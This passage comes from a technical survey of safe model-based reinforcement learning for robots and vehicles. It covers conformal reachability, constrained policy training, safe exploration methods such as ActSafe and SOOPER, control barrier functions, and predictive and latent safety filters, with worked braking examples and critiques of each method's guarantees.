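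| Task | SLS²: safe | SLS²: safe and reached goal | Same planner without tubes: safe | Learned safety filter: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 89% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes clearly helped on the cube and rope tasks. On the rope task, the planner without them reached the goal slightly more often (92%), but many of those runs hit the obstacle. Still, 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. SLS² took 0.36 to 0.65 s to compute each step, while the cube and rope recordings contain a new action every 0.05 s. A simulator can pause during this computation, which a moving robot often can't do. The team also moved a rope with real robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

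The theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent states and actions stay inside the tube for one plan. In the tests, a plan had 5 or 10 steps, whereas a whole run involves many plans. The theorem assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the tube is correct for the nonlinear model even though SLS computes it from a linear approximation.

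Staying inside the tube is safe only if the classifier is right about every state in it. The theorem doesn't account for the classifier's calibration or error rate. If the classifier misses an obstacle, the system can stay in the tube and still collide.

The chosen probabilities were also modest, with a calibration level of 0.4 for the rope task. If this level applies to a whole 10-step plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. If it applies to each step, the theorem guarantees nothing over 10 steps. The perfect safety record on this task is therefore an experimental result that far exceeds the theorem's guarantee.

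### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, measure the error of whole predicted runs instead of single steps. Their method, ReCORS, trains a policy and a model together. It then tests the finished policy as follows:

1. Run the policy from 1,000 random starting states and record how far the real state is from the predicted one after each step.
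2. Calibrate a region around each predicted state so that, for at least 90% of runs, every real state lies inside its region.
3. Draw 2,000 new starting states and predict a run from each.
4. Count the starts for which no region touches the failure set.

If V of the N new starts pass, the probability that a run is safe is at least

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α = 10% is the share of runs that may leave their regions and δ = 5% allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the result is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. With these settings, the method can't certify any policy above that level. A stricter α would raise the limit but enlarge the regions, so fewer starts would pass.

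The proof also requires the 90% to hold for each starting state separately, but conformal calibration normally provides it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α removes this requirement and lowers the maximum slightly, to just under 83%.

The number of calibration runs limits the horizon too. If the method divides the 10% equally among the steps, 1,000 runs are enough for at most 100 steps. Another method calibrates one number for the whole run, the largest weighted error across all steps. Ma and colleagues expected this to give smaller regions, but in most tests the two methods gave nearly the same result.

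In balancing a pole on a cart, ReCORS certified its policy as safe with high probability for 50 steps, or 2.5 s, and none of the five other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some competitors had equally good guarantees only because their drones hardly moved. Several others earned more reward than ReCORS on some tasks, but with much weaker safety. All the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that the agent can observe the full state.

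### What the margin costs

A longer horizon divides the permitted risk among more steps, but this increases the margin only slightly. Spreading 1% over 100 steps instead of 20 raises the vehicle's margin from 1.65 m to 1.86 m. Growth in the error has a much larger effect. If the error's standard deviation doubles to 1 m, the margin for 20 steps becomes 3.3 m. The vehicle then has no admissible plan that stops in its target set, which ends 3 m from the wall.

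Feedback keeps errors from building up without limit, but the plan still needs a margin as wide as the tube. For example, a robot in a corridor might have 50 cm free on each side and make errors of up to 5 cm per step. Without corrections, no plan longer than 10 steps is admissible. With feedback that keeps the robot within a tube extending 25 cm to each side of its planned path, it can plan any number of steps along the corridor. But it can't plan to go through a doorway with 20 cm free on each side, even if the real errors are nearly always small enough for it to pass safely. The designer can slow the robot down, improve its model or sensors, or accept more risk. The designer can also shorten the planning horizon, provided every plan ends in a state that the robot can keep safe despite the errors, such as standing still.

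A margin can also be too small because the calibration data came from different behaviour, as in the robot-arm experiment described earlier. ReCORS avoids this problem by calibrating on runs of the finished policy. The designer of a replanning system can do the same by recording the prediction errors on the plans the planner chooses. But if the designer then changes the margin, the planner will choose different plans, and the designer will have to calibrate again on new runs.

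SLS² calibrates on expert recordings and relies on its region of familiar latent states to keep the planner close to those recordings. This may not stop model exploitation. When Tian and colleagues examined the failed plans on a cube-moving task, 95% of the predicted final states were as close to the training data as real images were, and only 3% of the planned actions were outside the training data's range. The states and actions looked normal individually, but the model was wrong about what the sequence of actions would do.

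## Training a policy inside the model and gathering data safely

SLS² takes about half a second to choose each action, which is too slow for many robots. A designer can instead train a neural network policy beforehand on simulated runs from the model. The policy can crash in these runs without damaging anything, but the model first has to learn from real data what leads to a crash.

### Learning from imagined runs

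Most of these methods repeat the following cycle:

1. Train the model on recorded images, actions, rewards and safety costs.
2. Encode a recorded image as a latent state.
3. Let the policy choose an action and the model predict the next latent state, reward and cost. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, often 15.
4. Estimate the run's total reward and total cost.
5. Change the policy to increase the reward, minus a penalty for cost.
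6. Raise the weight of the penalty if the cost is over budget, and lower it if the cost is under.
7. Run the policy in the real environment and add the results to the recordings.

The estimated cost J of an imagined run with n steps is

J = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(zₙ)

where the cᵢ are the predicted costs, γ is the discount factor, and V is a second network's estimate of all cost after the last latent state zₙ. Fifteen steps of 0.1 s cover 1.5 s, but the vehicle needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s. If it brakes too late, the crash may come after the imagined run ends, and then only V can account for it.

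Let Δ = J − d be the amount by which this cost exceeds the budget d. A common method changes the policy to minimise

−(predicted reward) + λΔ + ½μΔ²

and then updates the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the penalty weight, by

λ ← max(0, λ + μΔ)

where μ is a step size that never decreases during training. Because of the squared term, each extra unit of cost counts λ + μΔ. With λ = 10 and μ = 5, it counts 15 when the policy is 1 over budget and 10 when it is exactly on budget. When the policy is 2 or more under budget, the method holds the penalty constant, so extra cost counts nothing.

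### Why training breaks the budget

Without the squared term, the penalty weight tends to swing back and forth, as in the two-route example. Suppose a policy is over budget by x. The pursuit of reward pushes x up at a rate of 1, and the penalty pushes it down at a rate of λ:

rate of change of x = 1 − λ

rate of change of λ = x

Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, the solution is x = sin t and λ = 1 − cos t. The weight λ rises while the policy is over budget, so it peaks at 2 when the cost returns to the budget. This heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, λ falls to 0, and the cycle repeats. The policy is over budget half the time.

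Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the general equation:

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, g for the excess cost and α for the multiplier's step size. The equation describes an oscillator in which A acts as friction. A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost as functions of θ. In the example both are linear in θ, so there is no friction and the oscillations never die out.

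Their remedy comes from industrial controllers:

λ = max(0, K₁ × present excess + K₂ × accumulated excess + K₃ × latest rise in cost)

With K₁ = 2, K₂ = 1 and K₃ = 0, the example's solution becomes x = te⁻ᵗ. The cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.37 instead of 1, and returns to the budget without falling below it. The squared term in the earlier method has a similar damping effect.

The policy still goes over budget once, because the penalty weight λ starts at zero. Starting it at 1 would prevent this in the example, but in practice nobody knows the right weight in advance, and it changes as the policy learns.

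A policy that meets its budget according to the model may exceed it in reality, as in the icy yard. The designer can instead update λ using the cost measured in real episodes, but λ then rises only after real violations.

### LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which samples five world models that are plausible given the data and trains the policy on the highest reward and the highest cost that any of them predicts. The high reward estimate encourages the policy to try new behaviour, and the high cost estimate discourages unsafe behaviour.

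As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym measures safety violations as a cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps and the other methods tested for at least 10 million, but only LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks. It failed to learn to push the box, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's limited view. Its cost during training was similar to that of the older methods, and the researchers left safety during learning as an open problem.

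*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cut the budget from 25 to 2. On five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, its policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. The paper kept the budget above 0 because a learned cost model may predict a small cost even in a perfectly safe state, and a planner would then reject every plan. In a simulated car race, SafeDreamer reduced skidding from 580 steps per episode to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the reward.

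SafeDreamer can also search for a plan at each step instead of using the trained policy. Searching earned more reward among moving obstacles. The trained policy was better at pushing a box because it had learned to wedge the robot into a gap in the box and push faster.

### Later methods

SPOWL, a 2025 method by Latyshev and colleagues, switches between a planner and a trained policy. The planner searches three steps ahead and proposes an action. The robot takes that action only if learned value networks predict that it will earn at least as much reward as the policy's action, at no greater cost. Otherwise, the robot follows the policy. The planner supplied over 60% of the actions. Planning alone did well on tasks with simple dynamics, while the policy alone learned faster on a four-legged robot. Because the same networks evaluate both actions, the switch gives no protection if they underestimate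 the cost of the planner's action.

The table shows results on Safety-Gymnasium after five million steps.

| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Point robot, push box | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
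| Car, reach goals | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Doggo (four legs), reach goals | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Ant (four legs), reach goals | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward on every task, but SafeDreamer had a lower cost on five of the seven, often because it had hardly learned the task. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data on the Ant task, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and Ant episodes can end sooner. All methods in this comparison received positions and lidar readings, whereas SafeDreamer's main results came from images.

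The final costs also exclude the cost accumulated during training. SPOWL's average cost per step implies a total of about 50,000 to 140,000 per task over the five million steps.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to robot policies that turn images and instructions into actions. It trains these policies entirely inside a video model, estimates reward and cost separately, and balances the two with a Lagrange multiplier.

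Pan and colleagues train policies for reach-avoid problems like that of the warehouse vehicle, which has to save battery but still reach its loading dock with at least a set probability. For the current policy, their method learns

V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γ × average of V over the next states}}

where h is 1 in the failure set and −1 elsewhere, and g is −1 in the target set and positive elsewhere. When V is negative, −V is the lower bound on the reach-avoid probability mentioned earlier. Suppose the robot's next step takes it to the loading dock with probability 90% and into a collision otherwise. With γ = 0.99, V is 0.99 × (−0.9 + 0.1) = −0.79, so the bound is 79%. It is well below 90% mainly because a collision subtracts from the score instead of counting as zero.

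A plain success probability gives the agent no feedback until it first reaches the dock. An agent that is also trying to save battery may therefore learn to stay near its starting point. To provide feedback earlier, the designer can let g vary with the distance to the dock. In simulated robot tasks, the method had lower running costs than the alternatives and met the success requirement more often. Pan and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for an approximate objective, but this does not guarantee that the policy reaches the required success probability.

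### Learning about danger without entering it

A safety cost of 50,000 during training is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. A model learns which states are dangerous from data about them, and collecting that data may mean entering those states. Early in training, most of SPOWL's data came from safe steps, so its short-range cost predictions were too optimistic. Its long-range cost predictions were high because the untrained policy really was unsafe, and a strict limit on predicted long-range cost stopped the robot from exploring.

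Data from safe states can sometimes show which other states are unsafe. If the designer measures the brakes 100 m from the wall, the result shows where the unrecoverable states near the wall begin. This works only if the brakes behave the same way in both places. Every method of safe exploration needs some assumption of this kind.

Suppose the vehicle always starts full braking 20 m from the wall, and the designer wants to find the highest safe approach speed without knowing how strong the brakes are. The designer knows that 5 m/s is safe. The designer also assumes that each extra 1 m/s of speed uses up at most 4 m more of the road. A test at 5 m/s leaves 17.5 m free, so any speed up to 5 + 17.5/4, or about 9.3 m/s, must also be safe. Testing the highest permitted speed each time gives:

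| Test | Speed | Distance left | Highest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m/s | 17.5 m | 9.3 m/s |
| 2 | 9.3 m/s | 11.4 m | 12.1 m/s |
| 3 | 12.1 m/s | 5.4 m | 13.4 m/s |
| 4 | 13.4 m/s | 2.0 m | 13.9 m/s |

The true limit is 14.1 m/s, and the vehicle gets close to it without ever touching the wall.

Now suppose the tyres slide in any stop from above 12 m/s, which reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s². The first two tests go as before. In the third, the vehicle needs 24.4 m to stop and hits the wall at about 5 m/s. The assumed limit of 4 m was wrong, and the earlier measurements did not show this. A more cautious limit of 40 m would allow only 5.4 m/s after the first test, so exploration would take far longer.

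SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea to noisy measurements. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate a range for each setting's safety, and treats a setting as safe only if the bottom of that range is acceptable. It then tests uncertain settings within the safe set that might either enlarge the set or be the best. Engineers have used such methods on real systems, but only to tune a few numbers at a time.

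### From single settings to whole policies

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe exploration to continuous control in 2017. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that has to keep falling as the system settles. If the algorithm can prove that this quantity falls under every plausible model, the system will settle safely, and new data lets the algorithm extend the proof to more states. Wendl, As and colleagues note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that the method needs a grid of states and a manual reset after every time step. In 2018, Torsten Koller and colleagues used MPC instead. Each exploratory plan needed a backup that would return the system to a safe set even in the worst plausible case. This keeps the system safe but does not guarantee that it ever finds the best policy.

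As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, explore with whole policies:

1. Fit a model with prediction μ and uncertainty σ, and treat any dynamics f as plausible if |f − μ| ≤ βσ everywhere, where β sets the level of confidence.
2. Keep only the policies whose expected cost is within budget under all plausible dynamics.
3. Run the one that visits the states and actions where the model is most uncertain.
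4. Update the model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the test in step 2.
5. After enough episodes, switch to maximising reward within the safe set.

A policy optimized only for reward may never collect the data needed to enlarge the set, and the best policy may lie outside the initial set.

ActSafe's proof guarantees that, with high probability, every policy it runs has an expected cost within budget. This rests on four assumptions:

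- The designer knows at least one safe policy to start with.
- Small changes in state or action cause only proportionally small changes in the next state and the cost, with known limits.
- The dynamics are as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The noise is random, independent and normally distributed.

If the dynamics change abruptly, as they do when tyres start to slide, the true dynamics may lie outside the plausible range. In that case the algorithm still produces a set of supposedly safe policies, but the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee applies, it limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

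The method also finds the best policy only among those it can reach from the starting set through small safe changes. The number of exploration episodes the theorem requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

In a simulated pendulum task with a Gaussian process as the model, ActSafe never violated the safety constraints, while versions that ignored model uncertainty did. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks instead. A network with random starting weights cannot predict which actions are safe, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for violations. This was less than 5% of the data, and violations were much rarer afterwards than with the comparison methods. On a real robot, someone would have to make those first steps safe in another way.

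Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy obtained from earlier data or a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action; otherwise it follows the cautious policy. For example, with a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, the robot can take an action with an estimate of 0.6 but not one with an estimate of 0.8.

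A simulated run ends wherever the switch to the cautious policy would happen, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to gather useful data.

SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks with changed dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, its average reward roughly doubled while its average cost stayed within budget. The proof makes assumptions similar to ActSafe's, and also requires the cautious policy to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from an ensemble, which may not meet the proof's conditions.

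### Where the first data can come from

An agent can learn about real danger from logged failures without causing new damage. But these failures are usually rare, and they come from whatever policy was in use at the time. Logs can still be enough to train a starting policy. In one of SOOPER's tests, a cautious policy trained on two million recorded steps met the budget, and the agent then improved it safely.

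A simulator can produce any number of crashes, including kinds that have never happened. But it differs from reality, and the designer has to bound the difference. If the simulator gives a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² and may be off by 0.5 m/s², the first policy has to be safe at 4 m/s², so it must start braking from 10 m/s at least 12.5 m from the wall. If real stops then show that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the policy can start braking 10 m from the wall. SOOPER's race car started this way, with a policy trained in a simulator built from the equations of motion.

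Human demonstrations can provide the first safe policy, but good drivers stay far from the boundary of the recoverable states, so their data contains little information about where that boundary is. A model trained only on successful stops may predict that every stop succeeds. A planner can also provide demonstrations. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, Dawood alternated runs planned by MPC with a robot's own trial and error, which helped it learn navigation tasks where rewards were rare.

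Sometimes the designer can make failure harmless instead. If the designer replaces the wall with a foam block, the vehicle can brake too late as often as necessary, and its stopping distances will be the same as they would be in front of concrete.

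## Checking each action before it is executed

A trained policy can brake too late on a road unlike any in its training data, and a planner can choose a plan that exploits an error in its model. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action just before execution. It passes the action if the predicted result is safe, and otherwise changes or replaces it. The filter doesn't need to know how the action was chosen, so it can check actions from a neural network, a planner or a person. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) compares filtering a human's inputs to electronic stability control in cars. The shields described earlier do the same job for models with a finite number of states.

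### Switching to a backup policy

The simplest filter uses the safety value V from the reachability analysis, which for the vehicle is d − v²/10, and a backup policy, which is full braking. At every step, it does the following:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Compute V for that state.
3. If V is above a threshold, execute the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

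Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, the planner never brakes, each step lasts 0.1 s and the threshold is 0. When the vehicle is 11.5 m from the wall, holding its speed would bring it to 10.5 m, where V is 0.5, so the filter allows the action. One step later, holding its speed would bring it to 9.5 m, where V is −0.5, so the filter brakes fully.

This filter intervenes as late as possible, which gives the planner the most freedom but makes the ride rough, because the brakes go from off to fully on in one step. Once the speed falls below 5 m/s, holding that speed for one step uses less than the 0.5 m of spare distance, so the filter briefly releases the brakes and then fully applies them again. A threshold of 0 also leaves no margin for delays or numerical errors, so designers often set it higher.

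### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* makes the filter act earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system counts as safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. If the rule always holds, h is at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, where h₀ is its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

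For the vehicle, let h = d − v²/(2 × 5) and γ = 1 per second. When the vehicle brakes at b m/s², h changes at a rate of −v + vb/5. The rule is then −v + vb/5 ≥ −h, or

b ≥ 5(1 − h/v)

At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, h is 10 and the right-hand side is 0, so the vehicle may hold its speed but may not accelerate. At the same speed and 12 m from the wall, h is 2 and the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The filter would then raise a planner's proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s², but would not change a proposal of 4.5 m/s².

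With several inputs, such as steering and braking, the rule is usually a single linear constraint, and a small quadratic programme finds the smallest change to the planned inputs that satisfies it. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's popularity to this simplicity. They add that a higher γ restricts the planner less but makes the filter more short-sighted. With γ = 2, the vehicle may hold 10 m/s until it is 15 m from the wall, and at 12 m it needs to brake at only 3 m/s².

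The rule assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. If a computer holds the braking at 4 m/s² for 0.1 s, starting at 12 m, h falls to 1.804, slightly below the 1.810 that the rule requires. A small margin makes up for the difference.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter passes an action only if it can find a plan that starts with the action and leads back to a safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's version works as follows:

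1. Search for a plan that obeys all the constraints, ends in the safe set, and has a first action as close as possible to the proposed one.
2. Execute that first action. If it equals the proposed action, the filter has changed nothing.
3. If the search finds no plan, carry on with the last plan it found. When that plan runs out, use a policy known to be safe from the set it ends in.

This filter is MPC with a different objective, which is to change the proposed action as little as possible, regardless of the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model error with the kind of tube described earlier. They prove that the system stays within its constraints if it starts where a plan exists and the disturbances stay within their bounds. The safe set need not be control-invariant, as long as the designer knows a policy that keeps the system within its constraints from any state in the set. The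 designer can therefore start with a small set, such as the states where the system is at rest, and enlarge it later.

The table shows how hard each filter makes the vehicle brake, in m/s², when it is travelling at 10 m/s and the planner proposes no braking. The predictive filter uses standing still as its safe set and has a horizon of a little over 2 s.

| Distance to the wall | Switching | Barrier, γ = 1 | Predictive |
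|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 12 m | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10.5 m | 5 | 4.75 | about 2.5 |
| 10 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10.5 m, the predictive filter brakes just hard enough to keep the vehicle recoverable, and must brake fully from the next step on. It doesn't need V, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its horizon must be long enough for the vehicle to stop.

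### How filters fail

The barrier rule can demand more than the brakes can deliver. Choi and colleagues use a definition that allows inputs of any size, so their safety theorem doesn't take such limits into account. Suppose the designer ignores the braking limit and simply sets h = d. Braking doesn't change d immediately, so the designer applies the rule twice, first to d and then to the resulting quantity d − v. With both rates at 1 per second, this gives

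b ≥ 2v − d

When the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and is 12 m from the wall, the filter requires braking at 8 m/s². The brakes can provide only 5 m/s², although that is enough to stop the vehicle in time. At 15 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the state still counts as safe because d − v is 0, but the vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop.

The function h = d − v²/10 avoids this because it includes the braking limit. As long as h is at least 0, the rule never requires braking harder than 5 m/s². This guarantee holds only if the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². With weaker brakes, the vehicle can briefly obey the rule even when it can no longer stop in time.

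A filter can also bring the system to rest in the wrong place. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction heads for a goal straight behind a round pillar, and h is its distance from the pillar. The smallest change that satisfies the rule is to slow down, since adding sideways motion would change the action more. The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there. If it starts slightly to one side, it slides around the pillar. If the obstacle is a long wall, a robot that starts to one side slides back to the point opposite the goal and gets stuck.

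In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested how often predictive filters get stuck. A simulated car had four possible parking places, and a learned policy proposed a route to each and weighted the routes by preference. In 50 of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy preferred. In all 50, a filter that stayed as close as possible to the preferred route stopped safely at the wall and never reached a parking place. A filter that considered all four routes together reached one in 98 or 99 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the horizon, without any collisions. The simulated car could stop within a single step of 0.1 s, so staying safe was much easier than reaching a parking place.

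Choi and colleagues describe another fault, which can arise when a barrier function covers only some of the state variables. The filter's corrections can then make the others grow without limit, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. For example, a filter that keeps a cart away from the end of its track might make the pole balanced on the cart fall over. Choi and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, all the variables stay bounded if an input that can push in only one direction can stabilise the uncovered ones. The input is restricted to one direction because the barrier rule sets only a minimum.

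### When filtering costs a learner nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although many researchers expect a filter to do so because it limits what a learning agent can try. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest control-invariant set that contains no failures, and always replaces it with one that keeps the system inside the set.

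In the proof, the filter is part of the environment. It does not change a policy that always stays in the safe set, so the agent can still learn that policy, and it corrects any other policy into a safe one. With the filter, the agent can therefore do as well as the best policy that is always safe, but no better. A learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary environment also converges in this one, and the agent stays safe throughout training.

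The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, and the designer has it.
- Every training run starts in the safe set.
- The environment and the rewards don't change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent uses the same filter in training and afterwards.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. The barrier filter with γ = 1 isn't perfect, because it forbids any acceleration at 20 m, where a little would still be safe. An agent trained with it can learn only the best policy that this filter permits. "Safe" here also means that the probability of failure is exactly zero, and if disturbances have no upper limit, there may be no safe states. The comparison is also only with other policies that never fail. In the earlier two-route example, an agent with a perfect filter would always take the long route, worth 6, although a designer who accepts failure on 1%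 of trips could get 6.8.

The last assumption explains some of the problems with filters. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions once the filter is added, and the repeated corrections make it oscillate. Training with the filter lets the agent learn what happens when the filter acts on its proposals.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle between walls. One filter used a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped without failing. The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The learned filter allowed some, but there were fewer than with either of the two methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final policies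 earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On the circle task, the agent also learned faster with the simulating filter, probably because it spent less time driving into walls. This filter used an exact simulator, which a real robot does not have.

Jun and Joa instead bound the possible loss using how much the filter changes the policy's behaviour, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a small change (a divergence of 0.01) and a maximum effect of 1 for any single action, the bound is 1,400, even though the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

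### Filtering from camera images

These filters need a formula or a simulator for the dynamics and a definition of failure. Neither is easy to write down for a robot that must not spill a bag of sweets. *Latent safety filters*, introduced by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from recordings:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions.
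2. Label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. Train a *failure classifier*, which gives a latent state a positive score if it is safe and a negative one if it is a failure.
4. Use this score as the margin in the safety Bellman equation, and learn V and a backup policy by reinforcement learning on runs predicted by the world model.
5. When the robot is working, predict the latent state that the proposed action leads to, and switch to the backup policy if V is at or below a threshold.

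The predicted runs start from real images. In the first test, they lasted only 25 steps so they wouldn't drift too far from the recorded data.

The classifier recognises failures that have already happened, while V also detects failures that can no longer be avoided. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier's score became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

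Nakamura and colleagues checked the method on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which a car moving at constant speed had to steer around a circular obstacle. The latent filter received only images and the car's heading, while a comparison filter, also trained by reinforcement learning, received the exact state. The latent filter wrongly accepted about 1.4% of the unrecoverable states and wrongly rejected 2.7% of the recoverable ones. The comparison filter accepted 5% of the unrecoverable states and rejected 1% of the recoverable ones, so the latent filter was more cautious. From 250 recoverable starting states, the latent filter's backup policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the comparison policy 246 times.

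These results depended on training data that covered all the car's actions. When the data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

The experiment with the bag of sweets used a DINO-WM model trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled sweets. The filter checked a policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 runs with it, a fall of 63.6%. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

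With only 15 runs, the four spills are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter also worked on bags of the same sweets in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds from another brand, whose bags were stiffer. The image encoder probably recognised these as similar bags, but the world model had no data on how they move. The method has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

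### Unfamiliar situations

A latent filter can miss a danger because the world model predicts an impossible safe outcome. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car driving into a region missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It estimates the epistemic uncertainty u of each transition from an ensemble, and replaces the classifier's score ℓ with

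min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a scaling factor. V then becomes negative in states from which the robot can't avoid either a known failure or an unfamiliar situation.

Conformal calibration sets ε so that familiar transitions rarely count as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects dangerous unfamiliar transitions. An ensemble's disagreement can even fall while the model's predictions get worse.

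In simulation, a robot had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe failed half as often as the unfiltered robot but intervened five times as often as the plain latent filter. A version that didn't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness failed slightly less often (18%) but ran out of time in 28% of runs. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had made a real robot knock over a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter did.

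### Constraints set at run time

A latent filter normally has to be retrained when the failure set changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user give the filter an image of what the robot must avoid. A state counts as a failure if it is too similar to that image. During training, the method picks random recorded images as the forbidden ones, so V learns to handle many constraints.

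Similarity in the world model's own latent space is unreliable for filtering actions. On the car task, a filter that used it accepted 48% of unrecoverable states. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network so that similarity would reflect the positions of the car or of objects. With this change, the filter accepted 8% of unrecoverable states, compared with 4% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle.

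The user can also adjust how far the filter keeps the car from the forbidden position, without retraining the filter. The team calibrated it on pairs of images labelled as similar when the car's positions were less than 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m apart. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

On a real robot sweeping sweets across a table, the filter recognised a forbidden region that three fixed filters all missed. The region lay between two of those used to train the fixed filters. But an image alone doesn't show which of its features is forbidden. Here the extra network had learned to compare positions, so the user could forbid a place but probably not, for example, a broken sweet. The method also handles only constraints similar to images in the training data.

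### Why a filter may have to refuse safe actions

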